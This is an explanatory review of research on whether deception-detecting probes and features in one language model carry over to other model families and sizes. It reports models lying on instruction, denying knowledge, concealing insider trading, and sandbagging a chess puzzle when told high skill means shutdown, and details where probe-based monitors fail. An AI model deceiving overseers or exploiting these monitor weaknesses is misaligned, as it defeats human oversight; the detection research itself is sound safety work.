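# Whether deception-related features in one language model carry over to other model families and sizes

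## What a deception feature is and what it would mean for one to transfer

Deception detection for large language models means identifying when a model's output contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. Some detectors read only the text. Others examine the numbers a model computes while it writes, which may differ when the model is lying even if the text shows no sign of it. Since about 2023, researchers have found deception features, which are patterns of internal activity that differ between honest and deceptive replies, in a number of models. Many of the best-known results come from a single model. Whether a pattern found there also exists in another developer's model, or in a much smaller one, has to be tested, and the answer depends on which of several meanings of "the same pattern" is used.

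### From activations to a score

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each through a stack of layers. Layers pass information to later layers through a vector, one per token, that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its length, the model's width, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector's values at a given layer and token are the activation, h.

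A direction is a unit vector in this space. Projecting h on it (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products) gives one number, the distance the activation reaches along that direction. A linear probe is a classifier of the same simple kind:

score = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for every entry of h, and b is a constant that shifts the cut-off. Researchers collect activations from replies they have labelled honest or deceptive, then use logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, to find the w and b that best separate the two groups. A reply has many tokens, so they usually score each token and average the scores.

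There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of the deceptive replies, average those of the honest ones, and subtract:

d = mean(h, deceptive) − mean(h, honest)

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argued for this difference-of-means direction in a study of true and false statements. When a second feature, such as topic, overlaps with the one being studied, logistic regression shifts its direction to avoid the interference and so misses the feature's own direction. Difference-of-means directions classified statements about as well as logistic regression and had more influence on the model's output when used in interventions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while difference-of-means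 directions were better for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does. So the methods do not all recover the same "deception direction", even from one model and one set of training examples.

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive replies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine deceptive-honest pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If we reverse the sign of every score, the deceptive reply scores higher in only one pair, and the AUROC falls to 0.11. A probe that had found nothing would have an AUROC near 0.5. A value far below that means the probe has picked up a real difference but tends to score honest replies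 higher on this data. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.12 on one kind of lie, although a probe trained the same way on the model's middle layer ranks the same replies well.

AUROC measures only ranking. A working monitor also needs a threshold, and a probe can perform much worse at a given threshold than its AUROC implies. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, includes a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

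Probes need labelled lies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not: it is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary,

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a learned direction, each fᵢ is zero or positive and gives that feature's strength, and c is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then inspect the text on which a feature is active and give it a name. In May 2024 a team at the AI company Anthropic did this at scale. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and found features related to lying and deception among them.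 They warned against reading much into this, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature that is active on stories about swindlers may have nothing to do with the model's own honesty.

### Lies, errors and kinds of deception

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish lying from inaccuracy by comparing the truth, the model's belief and the model's statement. A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it lies if it makes a statement that contradicts its belief and intends the listener to accept it. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text is therefore wrong but not lying. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is open to dispute, so the researchers use an operational test. They ask about a fact several times in neutral terms and, if the answers agree,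 count that answer as the model's belief. Then they put the model under pressure and see whether it contradicts that answer.

The distinction matters because a probe fitted on true and false sentences might respond to falsehood alone. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) built a control for this from two copies of GPT-2, a small, old model. One copy learned the right answers but gave wrong ones whenever a trigger word appeared, while the other learned only the wrong answers. Both produce the same false output, but only the first contradicts something it learned. The first copy's activations were measurably more complex, with more of their content outside the eight strongest directions. However, the trigger word appears only in the first copy's prompts, so it might explain some of the difference.

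Studies of deception features use several kinds of lie, and their results depend heavily on which kind they use. The most common is instructed deception, where the prompt either tells the model to lie or gives it a role with a reason to mislead. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company spokesman whose manager wants a drug recall blamed on packaging instead of contamination. They regard their role-play labels as less certain than the rest, because the model may represent itself as playing a character who would deny the fact, rather than as lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) adopt the convention that a reply is a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, whatever the character believes.

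Denial of knowledge is harder to detect from the text. A user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows some fact, and the model says it does not, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. A model that did not know the fact could answer in the same words. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. When Hopkins and colleagues told a model it would be shut down if its chess rating passed a limit, it chose the worse of two moves in a puzzle it otherwise solved.

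Spontaneous deception is lying that no prompt asks for, and it would matter most in a deployed system. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared it with instructed deception within one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The directions for the two settings overlapped but were not the same, with a cosine of about 0.5, where 1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular and chance was 0.011. Anyone claiming that a deception feature transfers to another model therefore has to specify the kind of lie, or the effect of changing the model will be confused with the effect of changing the kind of lie.

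### The finding whose reach is in question

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) reports the result that later work most often tries to repeat or extend. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tried two training sets. The first paired two copies of the same true fact, one following a system prompt (the standing instruction at the head of a conversation) that described the assistant as honest, the other following one that described it as dishonest. They trained the probe only on activations from the part of the fact before its last few words, where the sentence could still end truthfully or not. Since the text of the fact was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the system prompt. The second set contained honest and deceptive responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

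They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in safety evaluations. The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

These results are striking for a detector that computes only one weighted sum per token. However, the 1% figure comes from conversations unrelated to deception, which are easier to distinguish from lies than honest replies in situations that encourage lying. The researchers judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence, and later tests found the approach much weaker on some other kinds of lie. The main limit for this report is that all of this evidence concerns one model of one size from one developer.

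### Why a probe cannot simply be copied

Applying w from Llama directly to another model generally won't test whether the finding carries over. The two models often have activations of different widths, and a list of 8,192 weights has no dot product with an activation of 4,096 numbers. Even when the widths match, nothing makes a given position in one model's residual stream correspond to the same position in the other's.

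For example, if the activation is h = (3, 1) and the probe is w = (1, 0), the score is 3. Rotating the whole space by a quarter turn changes the activation to (−1, 3), and the old probe gives −1. If the probe is rotated as well, to (0, 1), the score is 3 again. A transformer's residual stream can be rotated in the same way without changing the model's behaviour, as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated too. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this on a real model, slightly modified to remove one small dependence on the axes. The rotation changed the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, by less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points. A probe from one model can therefore give meaningless scores on another model that computes exactly the same function.

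The axes of trained models are not entirely random, probably because of a quirk in the usual training algorithm, but the regularity is slight. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each axis of one model with the most similar axis of another, using 12 models from six families. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. Two copies of one small model that differed only in their random seed reached only 0.30. Even these figures depend on a search for the best match for each axis, which is not part of copying a feature directly from one model to another.

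The representation spaces of independently trained models have fairly similar shapes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how 23 language models from five families arrange 1,456 words relative to one another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, similarity in the late layers averaged 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the word labels were shuffled. This similarity makes it reasonable to look for a map between two models' spaces, which is needed because the models use different coordinates.

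### Three senses of transfer

A deception feature transfers in the weakest sense if the method used to find it also works on a second model. Researchers collect activations from the second model, fit a new probe and get a similar AUROC. Most multi-model studies do this kind of replication. For instance, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) fits a separate lie detector to each of four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

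Cross-model transfer is a stricter test, in which the detector trained on the first model is kept unchanged and a map converts activations from one model's space to the other's. The map is fitted on activations from running both models on the same text. If the detector still works, the two models must encode the relevant difference in ways that the map preserves. The third possibility is that a single feature in the first model's SAE dictionary has a counterpart in the second model's dictionary that is active on the same text and has the same effect when used for steering.

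Replication can succeed even if both stronger claims are false. A freshly fitted probe will use whatever separates its training examples, and von Klinski and colleagues point out that in several well-known training sets, the system prompt alone predicts the label. Any competent model encodes some information about its instructions, so a probe could reach a high AUROC in every model tested even if the models share no deception feature.

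A probe transferred from one model to another can fail even when the second model contains the information the probe is meant to detect. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) provides direct evidence of this for ordinary text classification. It transfers probes from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model in the same Pythia series. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about programming code and the language of a text. Retraining them on the larger model restored their performance, so that model did contain the information, but in a form the transferred probes could not use.

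The claim that individual features have counterparts in another model is stronger still. A probe's w can combine small contributions from many SAE features, and two models might divide the same total among quite different sets of features. The probes would then agree even though no feature in one model's dictionary matched any feature in the other's.

### What agreement between models could come from

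Two models could agree in any of these senses for at least four reasons, and most comparisons change several factors at once. For example, comparing a 70-billion-parameter Llama with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changes both the developer and the size.

Family is the loosest of the four. Models in one series usually share design, data and training methods, so we can't tell from agreement within a series which of these produced it. Architecture is narrower. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) uses rotation to align five models from four organisations, including one that is not a transformer, and matches texts across them with 91–93% accuracy at the final layer. Models can therefore agree without sharing an architecture. The result did not extend to the middle layers, where researchers often apply deception probes.

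Differences in factual knowledge complicate comparisons between small and large models. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that factual accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A false answer counts as a lie only if the model could have answered correctly, so the lies that researchers collect from a small model will cover fewer and easier facts than those from a large one. A difference between the two models' probes may therefore reflect these examples as much as how each model encodes deception.

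Shared ancestry is the easiest cause of transfer to overlook. Many released models are fine-tunes, meaning existing models given further training. Fine-tunes of the same model start from the same weights, so their activations start out in the same coordinates. A probe may carry over between them without a map between their activations, but this is weak evidence about models trained from scratch. Al Zami and colleagues study fine-tunes trained to lie on purpose, and run each transcript through the original model too. If a detector separates the lies only on the fine-tune's activations, it is responding to something the extra training added, not to the text. Models from different companies can also share ancestry when one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's, so testing a probe on another company's model does not guarantee an independent test.

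## The same method refitted on different model families

Most evidence that deception features recur across models comes from researchers refitting the same method on each one. In an early and broad example, *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, Yang and Buzsaki (2024) induced 20 chat models to state things they knew to be false. The models ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families. The representation of deception developed across the layers in the same three stages, regardless of family or size. How far a model progressed through the third stage predicted whether it was capable of lying.

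They then used patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Only a small set of layers and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) was responsible for the lies. In every model tested, this set was in the third stage, and steering reduced lying only when applied to third-stage layers.

Patching and steering give stronger evidence than a high probe score, since a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The 20 models share a sequence of stages, but two models could go through the same stages and still represent a lie along unrelated directions. The researchers also induced every lie themselves, so the result may not extend to spontaneous deception.

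### Four models on one benchmark

Al Zami and colleagues compared four families in much more detail. Their data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025. Four open-weight models wrote the replies: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it. Each model's detectors are therefore applied to lies that model wrote.

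The benchmark has seven datasets. One covers instructed deception, one insider trading that the model conceals, and one a game in which the model has to be convincing. Two use hazardous questions, on which the model either picks a wrong answer or denies knowing the right one. The last two come from models fine-tuned to lie. Of the other five, Llama has all five, Mistral has four, and Qwen and Gemma have three each. Gemma has neither of the sets with hazardous questions.

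Al Zami and colleagues wanted a direction that did not depend on the quirks of one set of labelled lies, so they built it from role-play, extending a method that Mahadik and Skapars had tried on smaller Llama models. The model answers the same 30 questions in each of 25 roles, using five versions of the system prompt per role. Twelve roles are deceptive, such as a spin doctor or an expert who poses as a novice, and 13 are honest, such as a fact checker or a novice who admits to being one. Another language model grades each reply from 0 to 3 for how clearly it plays the role, and only replies with a 3 count. Averaging the activations over a role's remaining replies gives one vector per role. If v₁ to v₁₂ are the vectors of the deceptive roles and u₁ to u₁₃ those of the honest ones, the persona direction is

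d = (v₁ + … + v₁₂)/12 − (u₁ + … + u₁₃)/13

They score a reply by its projection on d, and no lie from the benchmark goes into the direction.

With only the 15 earlier roles, the direction had an AUROC of 0.148 at layer 20 of Llama on the dataset about denying hazardous knowledge. The deceptive characters in those roles control what they disclose, but none of them pretends not to know something. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added ten roles, four that deny knowledge they have and six honest counterparts. They called the direction from all 25 roles the extended direction.

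They compared the persona direction with an ordinary probe trained on one dataset and tested on each of the others, averaging the AUROC over all such pairs. They tested the persona direction the same way, except that the training data set only its sign and scale. Each figure therefore measures transfer between datasets within a single model. Comparing the columns shows whether the persona direction's advantage replicates across model families. All results below are from the middle layer of each model.

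| | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, mean AUROC on other datasets | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Extended persona direction, same measure | 0.916 | 0.453 | 0.810 | 0.921 |
| Difference | +0.184 | −0.106 | +0.094 | +0.175 |
| Lies the persona direction catches when 1% of honest replies are flagged | 47% | 2% | 14% | 43% |
| Role-play replies graded fully in role | 69% | 28% | 68% | 96% |

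The persona direction outperformed the ordinary probe on three models, by margins far larger than the sampling error, but did worse than chance on the fourth. On Llama it also outperformed directions built the same way from randomly chosen roles, so the choice of roles to contrast matters. Ranking well did not make it usable for detecting lies, since on Mistral it missed 86% of them at a strict threshold.

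### Why Qwen differs

On Qwen, the extended direction transferred worse than the ordinary probe even after the researchers improved the model's role-playing, an obvious possible cause. At first, only 28% of Qwen's replies were fully in role, so few that the researchers also had to include replies graded 2. They then built a second set of replies, moving the role from the system prompt to the user's message and adding an instruction to stay in character. This raised the share fully in role to 69%, the same as Llama's, but the extended direction still scored 0.469 against the ordinary probe's 0.559.

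The mix of datasets does not explain Qwen's failure either. On Qwen's three datasets, the extended direction averages 0.867 for Llama and 0.441 for Qwen. Even on instructed deception, Qwen scores 0.597, while the other three models all score above 0.94. The problem also extends beyond role-play. A supervised probe trained at the same layer on standard pairs of honest and dishonest instructions averaged 0.498 on Qwen's datasets and between 0.76 and 0.79 on those of the other models.

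Much of the failure comes from one dataset. On denials of hazardous knowledge, Qwen's extended direction scored 0.187, so it reliably ranked the replies in the wrong order. Without that dataset, the direction from the second round of role-play scored 0.674 on transfer, compared with 0.608 for the ordinary probe. A direction built only from the ten new roles, which are all about having or lacking knowledge, also worked on Qwen, scoring 0.725 with the denials included. The inversion therefore comes from the 15 earlier roles, and Al Zami and colleagues could not say why these behave differently in Qwen.

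The choice of layer also matters. The researchers fixed the middle layer in advance for all four models, which prevents them from picking the layer with the best result but assumes that layers at the same relative depth serve the same function in every model. On Qwen, the extended direction stayed near chance through the first 71% of the network, then reached 0.852 at a deeper layer. That number is probably too high, because they found the layer by searching 16 depths after seeing the results. The ordinary probe also did equally well there. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that Qwen lacks the feature altogether.

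Gemma's success is just as sensitive to the choice of layer. The extended direction scores 0.921 on transfer at layer 31 of 62, but 0.425 three layers earlier and 0.832 three layers later. The drop is so steep partly because the scoring procedure flips the direction's sign for every test set if it ranks a single training set the wrong way round. If the researchers had fixed a slightly earlier depth, Gemma would have been the family where the method fails. The persona direction beat the ordinary probe at all 16 depths on Llama, but at only nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen.

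The best layer for a probe also varies among smaller models. In an informal experiment on prompted sandbagging, probes reached 90–96% accuracy on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the best layer was 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 12 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 4 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. With only 32 pairs of prompts, many layers may have performed about equally well, so the exact positions mean little. A peak as early as layer 4 also suggests that the Gemma probe was picking up the wording of the prompt. The Gemma and Qwen probes both wrongly flagged harmless prompts containing the word "sandbag". Still, anyone repeating a probing study on a new model family would be unwise to reuse the layer number, or even the relative depth, from the old one.

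### Lies and honest answers in the same words

A high AUROC can come from vocabulary. Of the 139 lies in Llama's set of denials, 125 say that the model does not know the answer, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies say so. A rule that flags every denial of knowledge reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

Al Zami and colleagues compared each direction with a stricter chance baseline than the usual AUROC of 0.5. They scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions and took the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs. For Llama's denials, this range extends up to 0.926 at the middle layer. Random directions can score this high because a difference in wording that affects much of the activation shows up along many directions. The extended persona direction's AUROC of 0.912 on this dataset is therefore within the range that chance can produce, even though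 it is well above 0.5.

For a fairer test, the researchers kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Some of these are lies and the rest are true. For the same test, they also built a second direction, the knowledge direction, without role-play. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody could answer because they ask for unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put each question in the benchmark's format and wrote the reply for the model, using the same two denials after every question. They then subtracted the average activation after the unanswerable questions from the average after the answerable ones. Since both groups contain the same replies, the wording of the reply cannot produce the difference.

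Only Llama and Mistral have a ready-made set of identical replies. The researchers reconstructed one for Qwen from the raw data, but for Gemma they had to use replies that share an opening sentence instead.

| | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies / honest denials | 78 / 112 | 435 / 128 | 494 / 729 | 34 / 85 |
| Upper edge of the random band | 0.733 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.622 |
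| Extended persona direction | 0.721 | 0.518 | 0.760 | 0.624 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.585 |

When the wording is held fixed, the extended persona direction loses nearly all of its advantage. It falls inside the band on Llama and Qwen and at the band's edge on Mistral and Gemma, although on Mistral the direction from the 15 earlier roles is above the band, at 0.784. So on denials of knowledge, much of what replicated across families was sensitivity to how a denial is worded.

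The knowledge direction does better, scoring clearly above the band on Llama and Mistral and just above it on Qwen. It does not score above the band on Gemma, but that result rests on 34 lies, too few to be conclusive. In all four models, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the direction may respond to the kind of question rather than to whether the model knows the answer. The questions used to build the direction have the same weakness, since a classifier given only their text can separate known from unanswerable questions 95% of the time.

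A further test was possible on Llama and Mistral, which each have a fine-tuned version that has information about the user's gender but denies having it. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 on Llama's version, slightly above the band's upper edge of 0.824, and 0.440 on Mistral's version, far below the upper edge of 0.765. The same direction on the same model can therefore pass one test of hidden knowledge and fail another.

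### Models fine-tuned to answer wrongly

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made matched pairs of models instead of collecting lies from existing ones. One copy of each model was fine-tuned on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and two sizes of Gemma-2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Linear probes separated the activations of the two copies perfectly in four of the models, within the first three layers, and almost perfectly in Pythia. On the same models before fine-tuning, the best probes had reached only 0.72 to 0.84.

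A control experiment considerably weakens this apparently unusually clean replication across four developers. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned pairs of copies on random portions of data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell these apart as well, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Any fine-tuning run leaves a recognisable trace, so a probe can get a near-perfect score just by identifying the copy. The trace and the supposed honesty direction were close to perpendicular (average cosine below 0.05 in every model), which suggests that the trace is not the whole explanation. The control can't settle the question, though, because scores already at the maximum leave little room to see what removing the trace would change.

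The probes also did badly on reworded questions. When Zolfaghari replaced words, changed the sentence structure or translated the questions into another language and back, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. Both the high scores and their dependence on the phrasing of the training questions replicated across families. Zolfaghari does not call the wrong answers lies, since nothing shows that the fine-tuned copies still hold the right answer internally.

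Zolfaghari found one clear difference between families in the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread. In Llama and Qwen it fell to about 1 in some early layers, while in both Gemma models it never dropped below 60. The two Gemmas differ in size by a factor of more than four and had somewhat different training settings, so their similarity suggests that the difference is related to model family. It may have little to do with wrong answers, however, because the calculation pools the activations from both copies and so covers every way in which the replies vary.

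### Newer models and mixtures of experts

The models above are nearly all dense transformers, in which every token passes through all of the network's weights. Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts, in which part of each layer consists of many parallel sub-networks (the experts), and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. A model called 30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token. The experts still write their output to a residual stream, so researchers can fit a probe in the usual way, but they have to test whether it works as well.

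In the widest survey, *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, including mixtures of experts and models released in 2026. They took general-knowledge questions that each model answers correctly in a neutral setting, and used 64 prompts to make it lie and 64 to make it answer honestly. They fitted two activation probes to every model. The first followed the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. For the second, they asked the model after each reply whether it had just lied, and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer.

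The median balanced accuracy over the models was 0.84 for the first probe and 0.82 for the second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, and chance is 0.5. Finding a usable signal for prompted lies is therefore routine, whoever developed the model. But the scores are well short of the near-perfect ranking in the original Llama experiment. Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code released with that experiment, which set the threshold for flagging a reply from the scores of single tokens instead of the average score of each reply. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive replies caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell to 73.2%, from 95–99% in the original results.

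Detector accuracy fell more when the kind of lie changed than when the model changed. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour, such as deliberately failing mathematics questions, and refitted the detectors on each. Median balanced accuracy dropped from 0.85 before this training to 0.52 after it for the first probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the second. All 13 were versions of two closely related Qwen models, so differences between model families cannot explain the drop.

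In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on nine models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Several are mixtures of experts, and the largest Nemotron has 550 billion parameters. The researchers used the same collection of about 163,000 labelled transcripts for every model. This avoids a problem with Liars' Bench, where the lies differ from model to model, so a gap between two families may be due to the lies. The drawback is that each probe is trained mostly on text that other models wrote.

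The training method carried over well. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the learning rate and other training settings on the largest Qwen model, then repeated the search on Kimi K3 and the largest Nemotron. In seven of eight combinations of model and probe design, the settings chosen on Qwen were the best or second best. On held-out transcripts, linear probes averaged AUROCs of 0.925 on Qwen, 0.923 on Kimi and 0.969 on Nemotron. A larger, non-linear probe that combines six layers and many tokens reached about 0.998 on all three. When the researchers used the probes to monitor tool-using agents with a hidden task, most probes scored above 0.90 on the largest model of each family, but on Kimi K3 the linear probes scored 0.89 and the best non-linear probes 0.98. A linear direction may therefore capture less of the relevant information in some families than in others.

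They also tested the probes on false statements that no prompt had asked for. Models from Chinese developers often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive subjects, but the same model sometimes answers the same question truthfully. On all but the smallest of the six Qwen and Kimi models, every probe separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

Similar failures occur in newer models. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and the 2026 model Gemma 4 31B, using answers the models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes did not reliably flag the false answers, particularly when true and false answers were given under the same character's prompt.

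### Architecture or family

Three series in Cooney and colleagues' survey include a dense model and a mixture of experts with a similar total number of parameters, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of architecture. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the probe that uses the follow-up question.

| Series | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.76 (32B) | 0.82 (30B-A3B) |
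| Qwen3.5 | 0.93 (27B) | 0.88 (35B-A3B) |
| Gemma 4 | 0.68 (31B) | 0.77 (26B-A4B) |

The mixture-of-experts model scores higher than its dense counterpart in two series and lower in the third, and no gap exceeds 0.09. The dense models differ much more from one another. Qwen3.5-27B scores 0.25 higher than Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size from another developer, and 0.17 higher than Qwen3-32B, an earlier model from the same developer. There are only three pairs, and balanced accuracy depends heavily on the threshold, but these results don't suggest that splitting a network into experts makes lies harder to detect. "Family" is also too coarse a label if two generations of Qwen can differ this much.

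Al Zami and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are both dense transformers with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, yet the persona direction did well on Llama and failed on Qwen. It also worked on Mistral and Gemma, which are less than half as large and have different numbers of layers. Neither size nor the overall shape of the network can explain this pattern. Differences in training are a more plausible cause, but the comparison included only one Qwen model, so the failure might be peculiar to that release. Yang and Buzsaki's method and the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues both worked on Qwen models.

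Family and size are harder to separate in Zolfaghari's experiment. Pythia-1.4B's results differed from those of the other four models. Its probes needed 23 layers to reach their best score, and they lost more accuracy than the others on a second set of questions. It was the only Pythia model, the smallest of the five, and the one with the most unusual training settings, and any of these could explain the difference.

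Agreement between families is also difficult to interpret because developers train on much the same web text, even when their models share no ancestry. A feature that appears in Llama, Gemma and Kimi could therefore come from shared training data rather than from something transformers have in common. Separating these explanations would require networks of different designs trained on the same data, which none of these studies has. The studies also include no model built entirely without attention. The closest is Nemotron-3, which combines attention with Mamba layers that pass information along the text through a running summary. The probes worked about as well on the largest Nemotron as on the largest Qwen.

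## How parameter count changes what probes find

Within a series, models with more parameters usually know more, follow instructions more closely and have a wider residual stream, all of which can affect a deception probe. For instance, a model that follows instructions poorly may fail to lie when told to. A probe could detect deception better in a larger model on data like the probe's training set but remain unreliable on other data. There is fairly good evidence that detection improves with size, though the gain depends heavily on the task. It is much less clear whether probes become more or less reliable on other data as models get larger.

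### Detection on familiar data

In most surveys that mix model families, larger models are easier to probe. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* covers 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size (correlation 0.81), or roughly 13% over the whole range.

Cooney and colleagues found a similar tendency in their survey of 31 models. Besides the two activation probes, they tried a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning and a classifier based on the probabilities of yes-or-no answers. All four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Gaps in the small models' knowledge can't explain the whole trend, since each model was tested only on questions it could answer.

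Cooney and colleagues measured capability with a benchmark index from the firm Artificial Analysis, not by parameter count. That index ranks Llama 3.3 70B below a much newer Qwen3.5 reasoning model with only 2 billion parameters. A correlation with capability may therefore reflect newer training methods as much as size. Comparing models within one series better isolates the effect of size.

Probes tend to perform better on larger models. In an informal test on three Llama models, AUROC on held-out examples from the training dataset rose from 0.863 at 1 billion parameters to 0.936 at 8 billion. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues found the largest differences between the smallest models and the rest. When they monitored tool-using agents with a hidden task, every probe design did far worse on the smallest Qwen3.5 and the smallest Nemotron-3 than on the larger models in the same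 series. The probes were trained on the same transcripts, so differences in training examples cannot explain the gap.

Probe scores on the small models also depended more on which question the researchers used. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and recorded the activations at the answer. Changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. A low score on a small model may therefore reflect only a poor choice of question.

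In another of their tests, the model first gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten. The researchers then hinted at a different answer, and the probe had to distinguish replies that followed the hint from those that kept the original answer. Detection was weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token. For mixtures of experts, parameters per token may predict probe performance better than total parameter count, but two models are too few to establish this.

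*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes within single families, with five Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion. Its main dataset, DolusChat, puts a set of facts in the system prompt, including one that somebody might want to hide. A user then asks about that fact, and the dataset supplies one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, new irrigation equipment has raised a farm's efficiency by 10%, and the deceptive answer claims almost 50%. People or other AI models wrote the answers in advance, so every model's detector is tested on the same text.

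On this dataset, neither model size nor family made much difference to the detector, a linear probe on the middle layer applied to the last token of the answer. Its AUROC exceeded 0.98 on every model, including the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen. AUROC tended to rise with size, especially in the Llama series, but scores this high left almost no room to improve. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers on every model above 1 billion parameters. Llama and Qwen models had nearly identical AUROCs at about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

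Size seems to matter a little more when the models write their own answers. In that version of the test, the AUROC was 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B, though the two models told different lies.

### A fall in undetected lies

The study's best-known result is that undetected deception fell from 34% on the smallest Llama to 14% on the largest. The study measured these rates after training that used the detector, so they depend on much more than how well the detector works.

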